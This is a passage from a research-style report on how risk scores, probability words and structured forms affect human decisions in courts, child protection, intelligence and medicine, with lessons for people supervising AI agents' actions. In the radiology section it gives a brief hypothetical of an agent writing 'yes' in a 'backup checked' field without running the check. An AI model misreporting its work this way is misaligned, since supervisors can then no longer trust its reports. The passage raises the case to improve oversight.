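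Whether the changed decisions were better is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the two groups anyway. A decision counts as a mistake if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or demands money from someone who would have behaved. The second kind of mistake is invisible. But because the groups are random, the same share of people in each would behave if released, apart from chance. If the judges in one group release more people who behave well, they must be demanding money from fewer such people. The difference in the total rate of mistakes is therefore

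(change in the share released who misbehaved) − (change in the share released who behaved)

and both terms are visible in the court records. For missed court dates, the first share went from 23.1 to 23.3 percent with the printout, and the second from 51.6 to 51.1 percent. By this simple calculation, mistakes rose by about 0.8 points. For new crimes they fell by 1.7 points, and for violent crimes they rose by 2.0. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a more refined method, also found no significant improvement. They found that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges on missed court dates and violent crimes, mainly because the formula was too quick to demand money. The judges who overrode it were therefore often right to do so.

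These are interim figures. In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised the trial's final report for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

Dane County's result is closer to the general pattern than Kentucky's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode the scores, and there was no sign that they relied on them too much. One exception is *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, in which Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked just before and just after a policy change and found that adopting a score reduced pretrial detention. One plausible reason Kentucky and Dane County differed is the direction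 of the advice. Kentucky's law urged judges to be far more lenient than they had been and shielded them from blame for it, while Dane County's formula recommended payment in about 36 percent of cases and judges demanded it in only 25 percent.

### Wrong scores in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether people notice wrong risk labels. Workers there answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a risk score for each call to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs and displayed scores that were too high or too low.

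In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they were using them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The faulty inputs included families' earlier contact with child welfare. Workers could look up the correct information in the county's data systems, according to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020).

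This is better evidence of control than a high or low rate of overrides. The workers' decisions responded to the facts when the label did not, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking. However, the study compared the decisions with the corrected scores, not with what happened to the children. It also can't show that the workers knew a score was wrong. They may have based their decisions on the call and the family's file, and given the score only a little weight each time.

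*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial that did track what happened to the children. At another American agency, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether workers had access to an algorithm while deciding which reports to investigate. In the latest version of the paper, which covers 4,681 cases, access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

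An earlier version of the paper reports that workers with the tool became less likely to investigate families with a high predicted risk and more likely to investigate families with a low one, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score. Grimon and Mills find that the workers examined other information more carefully, especially the information that the algorithm emphasised. The score seems to have helped by directing their attention to parts of the record, so measuring how often they agreed with it would have missed the benefit or even made it look like a failure.

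A second trial had more expected results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The trial shows that a score can improve the results of people who have the records, but it doesn't show how often those people corrected the score.

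### How much the case details explain

Judges, like child-protection workers, had case details as well as a risk label, so access to those details alone doesn't explain why child-protection workers do better. In Dane County, judges had a sworn account of every arrest, and in Kentucky they heard about the defendant by phone. All of these trials measured the effect of adding a score to a record that everyone already had. None tested how much the record adds to a label, which would require giving some people the label alone and others the same label with the record.

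Other evidence from the courts suggests that details alone are not enough. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022; final version 2025) studied what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the few judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predict misconduct. The sample has only 62 judges, so the contrast is suggestive, but it implies that a more detailed report helps readers who know which details matter and can mislead those who don't.

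The overrides in the two settings also corrected different kinds of error. In Allegheny County the scores contradicted the record, so anyone who looked up the family's history could find the error. The algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues was working as intended, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting a stranger's behaviour better than a statistical model. An AI agent's supervisor may face either task. If the agent labels a command "low risk" and the record shows that it deletes a customer database, the supervisor can catch the mistake by reading the record. To predict whether a correctly described restart will cause trouble, the supervisor needs knowledge that the record may not contain.

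The two settings also differ in staffing and feedback. The child protection workers in Grimon and Mills's study discussed cases in teams, whereas a Kentucky judge decided alone after a few minutes on the phone. Workers can learn from an investigation because it usually reveals something about whether it was needed, but a judge who jails a harmless person never learns that release would have been safe.

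Judges may also override a score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from the algorithm's advice towards leniency for reasons that included the defendant's age. A judge who thinks young people deserve lighter sentences is not misjudging their risk. But the same study found that Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied, which is harder to defend. The rate of overrides doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of departure.

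Accountability also affects how people use risk labels. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments (2025)*, based on qualitative research in four large American criminal courts, describes how judges consider the legitimacy of their decisions when they use risk scores, under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures that often conflict. A judge whose release decision could end up in the news has a reason to follow a cautious label even when the details point the other way, and a more detailed report would not remove that reason.

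## Experiments on confidence words and numerical probabilities

Words such as "probably" have no fixed range unless an organisation sets one, unlike "moderate risk" in Kentucky's courts, which stood for a fixed range of scores. An agent that reports "fairly confident" therefore leaves its supervisor to guess the number. American intelligence analysts encountered this problem in 1951. Psychologists and political scientists have since measured how much readers' guesses differ and how much accuracy is lost on a coarse scale.

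### Kent's chart and its successor

In March 1951 an intelligence estimate for the US government called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay he wrote almost fourteen years later, that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed to the wording with him what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

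Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched phrases to odds. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. The second had five: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). An analyst who meant 15 percent had no phrase for it. Kent kept the bare word "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, a useful label that many risk scales lack.

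Kent never got the agencies to adopt the chart. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that such precision was bogus and that many readers would miss it anyway. Other offices had their own codes, and the analysts who studied aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

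The present American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives two sets of words for seven bands:

| Phrase | Alternative | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
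| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, with high confidence. In practice, people confuse the two. According to the National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. If an agent reports only "high confidence", its supervisor can't tell whether it has checked a lot of evidence or just thinks the action will probably work.

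### What readers take the words to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has a similar scale. "Very likely" means more than 90 percent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability its writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, others could open the official table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

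A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent. The table helped only a little. Even when it was one click away, only about one in seven of the ranges people gave for the four terms lay wholly inside the official range. Printing numbers beside the words, where people could not avoid seeing them, cut the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent and lowered the median guess for "very unlikely" from 33 to 17 percent.

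*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges with the terms brought people's readings closer to the official scale and made them more consistent across languages.

Budescu and his colleagues also tested new definitions of the four phrases. They kept the same number of labels but set the boundaries using the meanings Americans give the phrases in daily life. British and Australian participants' readings matched the new definitions about 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. Budescu also recommended categories that do not overlap, since on the IPCC's scale something with a 5 percent chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

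A supervisor who reads an agent's probability phrases as closer to the middle than the agent meant can be too cautious or not cautious enough. If he takes "very unlikely" harm to mean a one in three chance, he will stop actions that he would have approved. He may also take "very likely" harm to be a risk still worth taking. A vague phrase can also mislead by sounding better than the estimate behind it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Kennedy took this as favourable.

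### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Even if everyone agreed on what each word meant, a scale with few words would lose some of what the forecaster knew. To measure this loss, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. People gave percentage answers to 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range that a single word would cover, then measured how much less accurate the forecasts became.

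They scored forecasts by squared error. If someone gives an event a 60 percent chance and it happens, the error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and if it doesn't happen, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a calibrated forecaster, whose stated chances match how often things happen, gives p but the report gives m instead, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)²

Before rounding, the average squared error is 1/6, however many bands the scale has. Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a band of width w adds an average of w²/12 if the forecasts are spread evenly over the band. Seven equal bands add (1/7)²/12, or about 0.0017, three add 0.0093, and two add 0.0208. These increase the error by about 1, 6 and 12.5 percent.

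The tournament data give this picture, with superforecasters being the top 2 percent of performers in each year:

| Forecasters | Average error before rounding | Increase with ICD 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
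| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The untrained individuals come close to the simple formula. Superforecasters lose far more because they often gave chances near 0 or 100 percent and were usually right. If someone gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the error is 0.0004. With three equal bands, the forecast becomes 17 percent and the error 0.028, about seventy times as much. Questions like this inflate the average increases, but the median increases for superforecasters are still large, at 10, 55 and 142 percent with seven, three and two equal bands.

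Rounding forecasts to ICD 203's seven labels reduces superforecasters' accuracy by 6 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for seven equal bands. ICD 203's end bands are narrower, so a forecast of 2 percent becomes about 3 percent instead of 7.

On average, a superforecaster could reliably use about eleven levels, as many as in the chart that Kent abandoned. Forecasters who had an hour of training or worked in teams also gained more from precision, but education and skill with numbers made little difference after the researchers accounted for how accurate each forecaster was. Forecasters in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers later rounded to stand in for words, assuming that readers would take each word to mean the middle of its band. Budescu and colleagues found that readers don't do this, so the loss from using real words is probably larger.

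### A cut in the wrong place

Squared error treats all parts of the probability scale alike, but a veto depends on whether the risk exceeds one threshold. Suppose an action yields 1 unit of benefit and, with probability p, also does 5 units of harm. Its expected value is 1 − 5p, so the supervisor wants to stop every action with a risk above 20 percent. If the agent reports every risk from 0 to 33 percent as "low", the supervisor can't tell which actions exceed that limit. If risks are spread evenly over that range, they average about 17 percent, so the supervisor does best to approve every action labeled "low", even though about two in five exceed the limit.

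| Report | Average value per action, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| The exact risk | 0.100 |
| Two labels, divided at 20% | 0.100 |
| Seven equal bands | 0.092 |
| Three equal bands | 0.056 |

Three equal bands raise a calibrated forecaster's squared error by less than 6 percent, but they remove 44 percent of the forecasts' value to this supervisor. Two labels that divide at his limit of 20 percent are more useful to him than seven that divide elsewhere. ICD 203 would also suit him, because it has a boundary at 20 percent. It would not suit a colleague whose limit is 10 percent, because "very unlikely" covers everything from 5 to 20 percent.

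If an agent reports a number, each supervisor can set their own limit and change it when circumstances change. Kent noticed a similar problem with words. He wrote that a 30 percent chance of something important deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the chart has to call it "unlikely", which will probably make it sound less likely than it is.

### Do numbers convey false precision?

Many intelligence officials have resisted using numerical probabilities because they think numbers make a guess look like a measurement. They worry that readers could then take risks they would otherwise avoid, or stop looking for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and on about 3,000 members of the public.

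In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. Half saw the probabilities in words and half in percentages. On a seven-point scale, percentages lowered the public's support for the proposals by 0.45 points. In the main group of 208 officials, support was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second group of 199 officials read only about the hostage rescue. Their support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while their support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. The public was also more willing to wait when it saw percentages. These results are inconsistent with the concern that numbers make readers reckless.

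It is less clear that numbers make readers careful. Friedman and colleagues translated each word into the middle of its band, so half the participants read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians and the other half read that the chance was 35 percent. But a review of earlier studies, which they use elsewhere in the paper, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. Those given numbers may therefore have been more cautious because they read of a risk about twice as large as the others imagined, in which case the numbers helped by correcting the false reassurance that the word gave.

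People can be less accurate when they give estimates as percentages instead of phrases. In one experiment, officials and members of the public judged the chances of 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases. Squared error was higher with percentages, by 14 percent among officials and 11 percent among the public. Other ways of converting the phrases to numbers reduced the gap, in one case to 6 percent for officials and 4 percent for the public, but did not remove it.

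The fineness of the scale can't explain this difference, because the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven groups as the phrases before scoring. The result therefore need not contradict the tournament, where precision improved accuracy. People who answered in percentages chose values near 0 and 100 more often, and were wrong too often when they did. Among the better half of the participants, there was no significant difference. Training also reduces this kind of overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that in a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved judgments.

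Some practitioners would still prefer a coarser scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes replacing ICD 203's seven bands with four, arguing that no one can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The standard doesn't require that precision, since most of its bands are 10 to 25 points wide, and the tournament suggests that good forecasters would lose information with only four. The analyst makes a stronger argument in reporting that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework. If reporters ignore a precise scale, readers who trust its definitions may be worse off than with a rough scale that everyone uses.

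### Confidence labels from language models

A language model can produce a percentage or a phrase with equal ease, and it can use a chart that matches the two, which Kent's poets resisted. But the confidence its words convey may not match the evidence it has. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that people assigned to that answer after reading the model's explanation.

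When people read the explanations that the models wrote by default, they overestimated how often the models were right. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, so adding explanatory text made the overestimation worse. When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' internal probabilities, people overestimated less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The new wording expressed only a few degrees of confidence, but it helped because it gave readers information that the models already had and had not passed on.

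That experiment used questions with known answers, and a supervisor who must decide on an action faces a different task. Still, it suggests testing any agent that writes its own reports to see whether its wording changes when its internal probability does.

A model asked for a numerical probability may still give a coarse or overconfident answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to overstate their confidence and mostly gave multiples of five between 80 and 100 percent, so they used only about five of the 101 levels on the scale. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was more encouraging. It found that the stated confidence of several chatbots of the time was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally, probably because training on human feedback had distorted those internal probabilities.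 Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents, but the disagreement between them is a reason to test each new model and each way of asking.

Models also have to interpret uncertainty words when one agent reports to another. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using such words. Seven gave answers much like people's. However, the models' answers also depended on whether the speaker's statement was true, which should have made no difference. An agent that summarises another agent's "probably" for a supervisor could therefore mix in its own opinion.

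### A finer scale and a better-calibrated one

Calibration and fineness are separate properties, and a change of format can improve one while harming the other. If an agent says "99 percent" about answers that are right 80 percent of the time, its overconfidence adds (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036 to the average squared error. Rounding the figure to 83 percent, the middle of the top third of the scale, cuts this to 0.001. The coarser scale does better here only because it happens to move the figure closer to 80 percent. Similarly, in the tournament, putting ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates into seven bands slightly reduced the median error.

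When deciding whether to veto an action, a supervisor can correct for poorly calibrated reports but can't recover a distinction that the reports leave out. For example, an agent might propose 100 actions, of which 90 have a 5 percent chance of doing harm and 10 have a 55 percent chance. The supervisor stops any action that he believes has more than a 20 percent chance of doing harm.

| What the agent reports | What a supervisor who believes it does | Harmful actions approved, on average |
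|---|---|---|
| 10% for every action | Approves all 100 | 10 |
| 1% for the safer 90, 15% for the riskier 10 | Approves all 100 | 10 |
| 5% for the safer 90, 55% for the riskier 10 | Approves 90, stops 10 | 4.5 |

The agent in the top row is perfectly calibrated, since a tenth of its actions do harm, but its reports don't help a supervisor choose between them, and writing "10.0 percent" would not change that. The agent in the middle row is badly calibrated, but its reports distinguish the two groups of actions. A supervisor who knows from past records that its "15 percent" actions go wrong more than half the time can read the figure as 55 percent and do as well as with the agent in the bottom row.

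Such a record takes many cases to build. It also lacks the outcomes that matter most, because nobody sees how the stopped actions would have turned out, just as nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Someone therefore has to keep running a sample of the stopped actions in a test environment where they can do no damage.

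## Studies of standardised reporting forms in medicine

Unlike supervisors who stop an agent's action, radiologists who look for breast cancer often find out whether a suspicion was right, because doctors usually take a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious. Radiologists report in a fixed vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), so researchers can check how often findings under each label turn out to be cancer. Hospitals have also compared forms with dictated reports and logged how doctors respond to warnings they can override.

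### Labels with a risk and an action attached

The American College of Radiology publishes BI-RADS for mammograms, ultrasound and MRI. Each category has a recommended next step, and most stand for a range of cancer risk.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not stated | More images |
| 1 | Nothing found | Practically none | Routine screening |
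| 2 | Benign finding | Practically none | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another scan after about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | 2–95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Over 95% | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already confirmed | Certain | Treatment |

In BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast imaging, the advice changes from another scan to a biopsy when the risk of cancer reaches 2 percent. Category 4 covers almost every risk above that threshold, and a single category is enough to recommend a biopsy as long as every risk in the range calls for one. Radiologists now divide it into 4A (low suspicion, 2 to 10 percent), 4B (moderate, 10 to 50 percent) and 4C (high, 50 to 95 percent), as *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4* (2025) explains. According to *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological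 Outcomes in Mexican Women* (2026), the subcategories were meant to estimate risk more finely and so support decisions about biopsy and follow-up.

The letter can matter even after everyone has had the biopsy, because a needle sometimes misses the tumour. Suppose it misses 5 percent of cancers. If a patient's risk was 6 percent before the biopsy, a benign result lowers it to 0.3 percent, and the patient can go home. If the risk was 75 percent, the same result lowers it to 13 percent, and the doctor should probably repeat the biopsy. A doctor who knew only that both patients were in category 4, with an average risk of, say, 40 percent, would put both at about 3 percent after a benign result. An agent's supervisor faces a similar decision about how closely to watch an action after approving it.

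Researchers compare the letters with biopsy results to see how well they separate levels of risk. *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* made this comparison for 419 abnormalities on MRI, and the Mexican study made it for 100 cases. *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) cites two more sets of results, one from Fujiwara and colleagues and one from Honda and colleagues.

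| Share that were cancer | 4A | 4B | 4C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended range | 2–10% | 10–50% | 50–95% |
| 419 abnormalities on MRI | 14.2% | 41.2% | 77.2% |
| 100 cases in Mexican women | 17.5% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | 1.8% | 11.8% | 67.5% |
| Honda and colleagues | 27.8% | 79.2% | 98.4% |

The cancer rate rises from 4A to 4C in every row, so the letters rank cases correctly within each group. They are less reliable for comparing cases from different groups. Honda's 4A cases were more than twice as likely to be cancer as Fujiwara's 4B cases, and Honda's 4B cases were more likely to be cancer than Fujiwara's 4C cases. Some of this difference may come from the patients rather than the radiologists, since a hospital that sees sicker people will find more cancer under every label. A doctor who receives reports from several hospitals needs to know each hospital's cancer rate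 for each label to interpret its reports, even though all the hospitals use the same published definitions.

Radiologists also disagree about which letter to choose. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* measured their agreement on ultrasound images with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.47 for category 4 as a whole, but only 0.34 for 4A, 0.22 for 4B and 0.33 for 4C. Agreement on the features used to choose a category also varied, from 0.66 for a mass's orientation to 0.33 for its margin, so some fields of a form can be much more reliable than others.

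Some researchers have proposed simplifying category 4 because its subcategories overlap. Careful readers would gain little from this, because they can already read "4B" as "4" if they distrust the letters. The letters harm only readers who overestimate their precision.

### When only the layout changes

In most of radiology, the traditional report is dictated free text. A form could improve on it by changing what the radiologist writes or by making the same content easier to read. Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005), in *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, isolated the effect on reading. They rewrote 12 dictated reports on abdominal and head scans as itemised reports with the same information. Sixteen senior medical students each read six reports in either format and answered ten multiple-choice questions per case, and they could look back at the report while answering.

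The students answered an average of 8.35 questions correctly and took just under six minutes per case. The format made no significant difference to their scores or speed, although the experiment was large enough to detect small differences. Blackwell's theorem would predict this for readers who have enough time, because both versions contained the same information. Still, 73 percent of the students who filled in a questionnaire preferred the itemised version and 20 percent preferred narrative, according to AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency*. A supervisor's preference for a report format is therefore poor evidence that he understands more from it.

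Layout may matter more when the reader has to rely on memory. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* describes a 2017 conference presentation by Bryan Buckley of a Dublin hospital, who reported that clinicians recalled findings and diagnoses better after reading structured reports. A supervisor who reads twenty reports and then decides from memory which agent to question is closer to Buckley's clinicians than to students with the page in front of them.

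### Fields that prompt and menus that omit

Forms make a larger difference when the radiologist fills them in from the start. *Structured Versus Non‐Structured Reporting of Inflammatory Bowel Disease Imaging* (2025) reviews three comparisons of how much the reports contained, and *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies* (2026) adds a fourth.

| Reports | Measure of completeness | Form | Free text |
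|---|---|---|---|
| MRI of the bowel | Features mentioned, out of 15 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| CT of the bowel | Features mentioned, out of 15 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| MRI and CT of the bowel | Reports with all 11 essential features | 77 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Ultrasound of the head and neck | Completeness score | 72.4% | 20.5% |

An empty field reminds the radiologist to mention something, and perhaps to look for it. Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, reviewed 63 papers, including one on trainees who read CT scans of the neck after accidents. With a checklist, the trainees missed fewer findings other than fractures, but they missed fractures as often as before, presumably because they were already looking for them. A similar checklist for facial injuries did not improve trainees' accuracy.

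A more complete report may be no more accurate. In the CT study of the bowel in the table, the form raised the number of features reported from 8.2 to 14.6, but Nobel and his co-authors list its effect on accuracy as minimal. In the head and neck study, accuracy rose from 12.5 percent with free text to 77.3 percent with the form. The accuracy score probably counted missing details as errors, since seven out of eight statements in the free-text reports can hardly have been false. If so, it partly measured completeness.

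Radiologists can also fill in a field without looking. Isaac Francis of the University of Michigan warns in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2019) that templates often come with normal findings already entered. A radiologist who forgets to delete them may report "no gallstones" in a patient who has no gallbladder. Francis adds that filling in the form takes time away from the images, which can lead to missed findings. An agent required to complete a "backup checked" field could similarly write "yes" because that is the usual entry, so the field improves the report only if filling it in makes the agent run the check.

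The best-designed experiment in the review by Nobel and colleagues found that standardised forms made reports worse. Annette Johnson and her colleagues gave trainee radiologists 25 brain MRI scans, each with a video of a senior doctor interpreting it, and asked them to write up the interpretation. Everyone used free text at first. Four months later, the trainees reported the same scans again, half of the trainees using free text and half using software that offered standard sentences in menus. According to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009), the reports written with the software were substantially less complete and a little less accurate, the opposite of what Johnson had expected.

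This result is compatible with the gains in completeness found elsewhere. Johnson's trainees already had the interpretation from the video, so the software could not prompt them to look for more. It could affect only how they recorded what they knew, and a menu makes that harder when a finding is not on it. The menus also supplied whole sentences, whereas most of the templates that Nobel and colleagues reviewed set out headings and left at least some of the wording to the radiologist. The trainees were also used to free text, so their unfamiliarity with the software may have contributed.

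The favourable studies also have weaknesses. Nobel and colleagues point out that hospitals often had experts agree on what a report should contain before building the template, so the improvement may come from the agreed list rather than the form. In some cases the same experts then scored the reports, and would naturally have favoured the ones that followed their list. None of the 63 papers compared one kind of form with another.

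### What surgeons decided

Surgeons can often remove a pancreatic tumour only if it has not grown around certain blood vessels, so they need this information from the CT report. In *Structured reporting of multiphasic CT for pancreatic cancer* (2015), Brook, Brook, Vollmer and colleagues compared one hospital's reports from before and after it introduced a template in April 2008. According to AuntMinnie's *Structured reporting of pancreatic CT makes decisions easier*, the earlier reports more often left out whether the tumour involved the main artery and vein nearby, whether any vessels were clotted, and whether the patient had unusual anatomy. Three surgeons judged whether the reports gave them enough information to plan an operation.

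| Reports with enough information | With the template | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First surgeon | 96% | 31% |
| Second surgeon | 69% | 43% |
| Third surgeon | 98% | 25% |

The surgeons then looked at the scans as well. When they had been unsure whether they could remove the tumour, they were more likely to reach a definite answer if the report followed the template. Brook and colleagues found an effect on decisions, which Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck did not test, and used a template that added information missing from the dictated reports. But the study measured the surgeons' confidence, not the outcome of operations, and a definite answer may be wrong. The second surgeon gained much less from the template than the other two, so a field that one reader needs may be of little use to another.

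In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, urologists found structured reports easier to read and search than free text, but their treatment decisions and surgical planning were much the same with either. The free-text reports probably already contained what they needed for those decisions.

Language models could let radiologists keep dictating while surgeons still receive a structured report. MDedge's *Can ChatGPT improve pancreatic cancer synoptic reports* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, converted 180 dictated reports on pancreatic cancer into structured ones. Two radiologists had established the correct entries for 14 key findings. Newer models should do this more reliably, but no model can extract a finding that the radiologist never dictated. *Analysis of free-form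 radiology dictations for completeness and clarity* (2015) found that in 109 of 295 dictated reports on pancreatic cancer, a reader had to go back to the images to understand whether the tumour involved the vessels.

A model that works only from the text of such a report has to leave the field blank or guess, and on the finished form a guess looks as definite as a finding. A template that the radiologist fills in while reading the scan can prompt her to check the images again. Working only from text is also a limitation when a model turns an agent's log into a form for the supervisor. The form may be quicker to read, but it cannot include the result of a test the agent never ran.

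### Warnings with and without tiers

Hospital software warns doctors when they order two drugs that can be harmful together. The doctor can usually override the warning, much as a supervisor can approve an action that an agent has flagged. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 of these alerts at two academic hospitals between February 2004 and February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but one displayed the alerts differently according to severity and the other displayed them all alike.

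| Alerts that doctors accepted | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100 percent acceptance rate does not measure how persuasive the top label was, because the software at that hospital refused to process the order. This "hard stop" prevents the dangerous combination by taking the decision away from the doctor and giving it to whoever wrote the rules. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence of the effect of tiers, since doctors could override them at both hospitals, but something other than the label may have caused the difference in acceptance. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with nearly the same figures, attributes the difference to fewer interruptions at the hospital with tiers. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways. At the hospital without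 tiers, doctors accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, so they could partly judge the severity for themselves.

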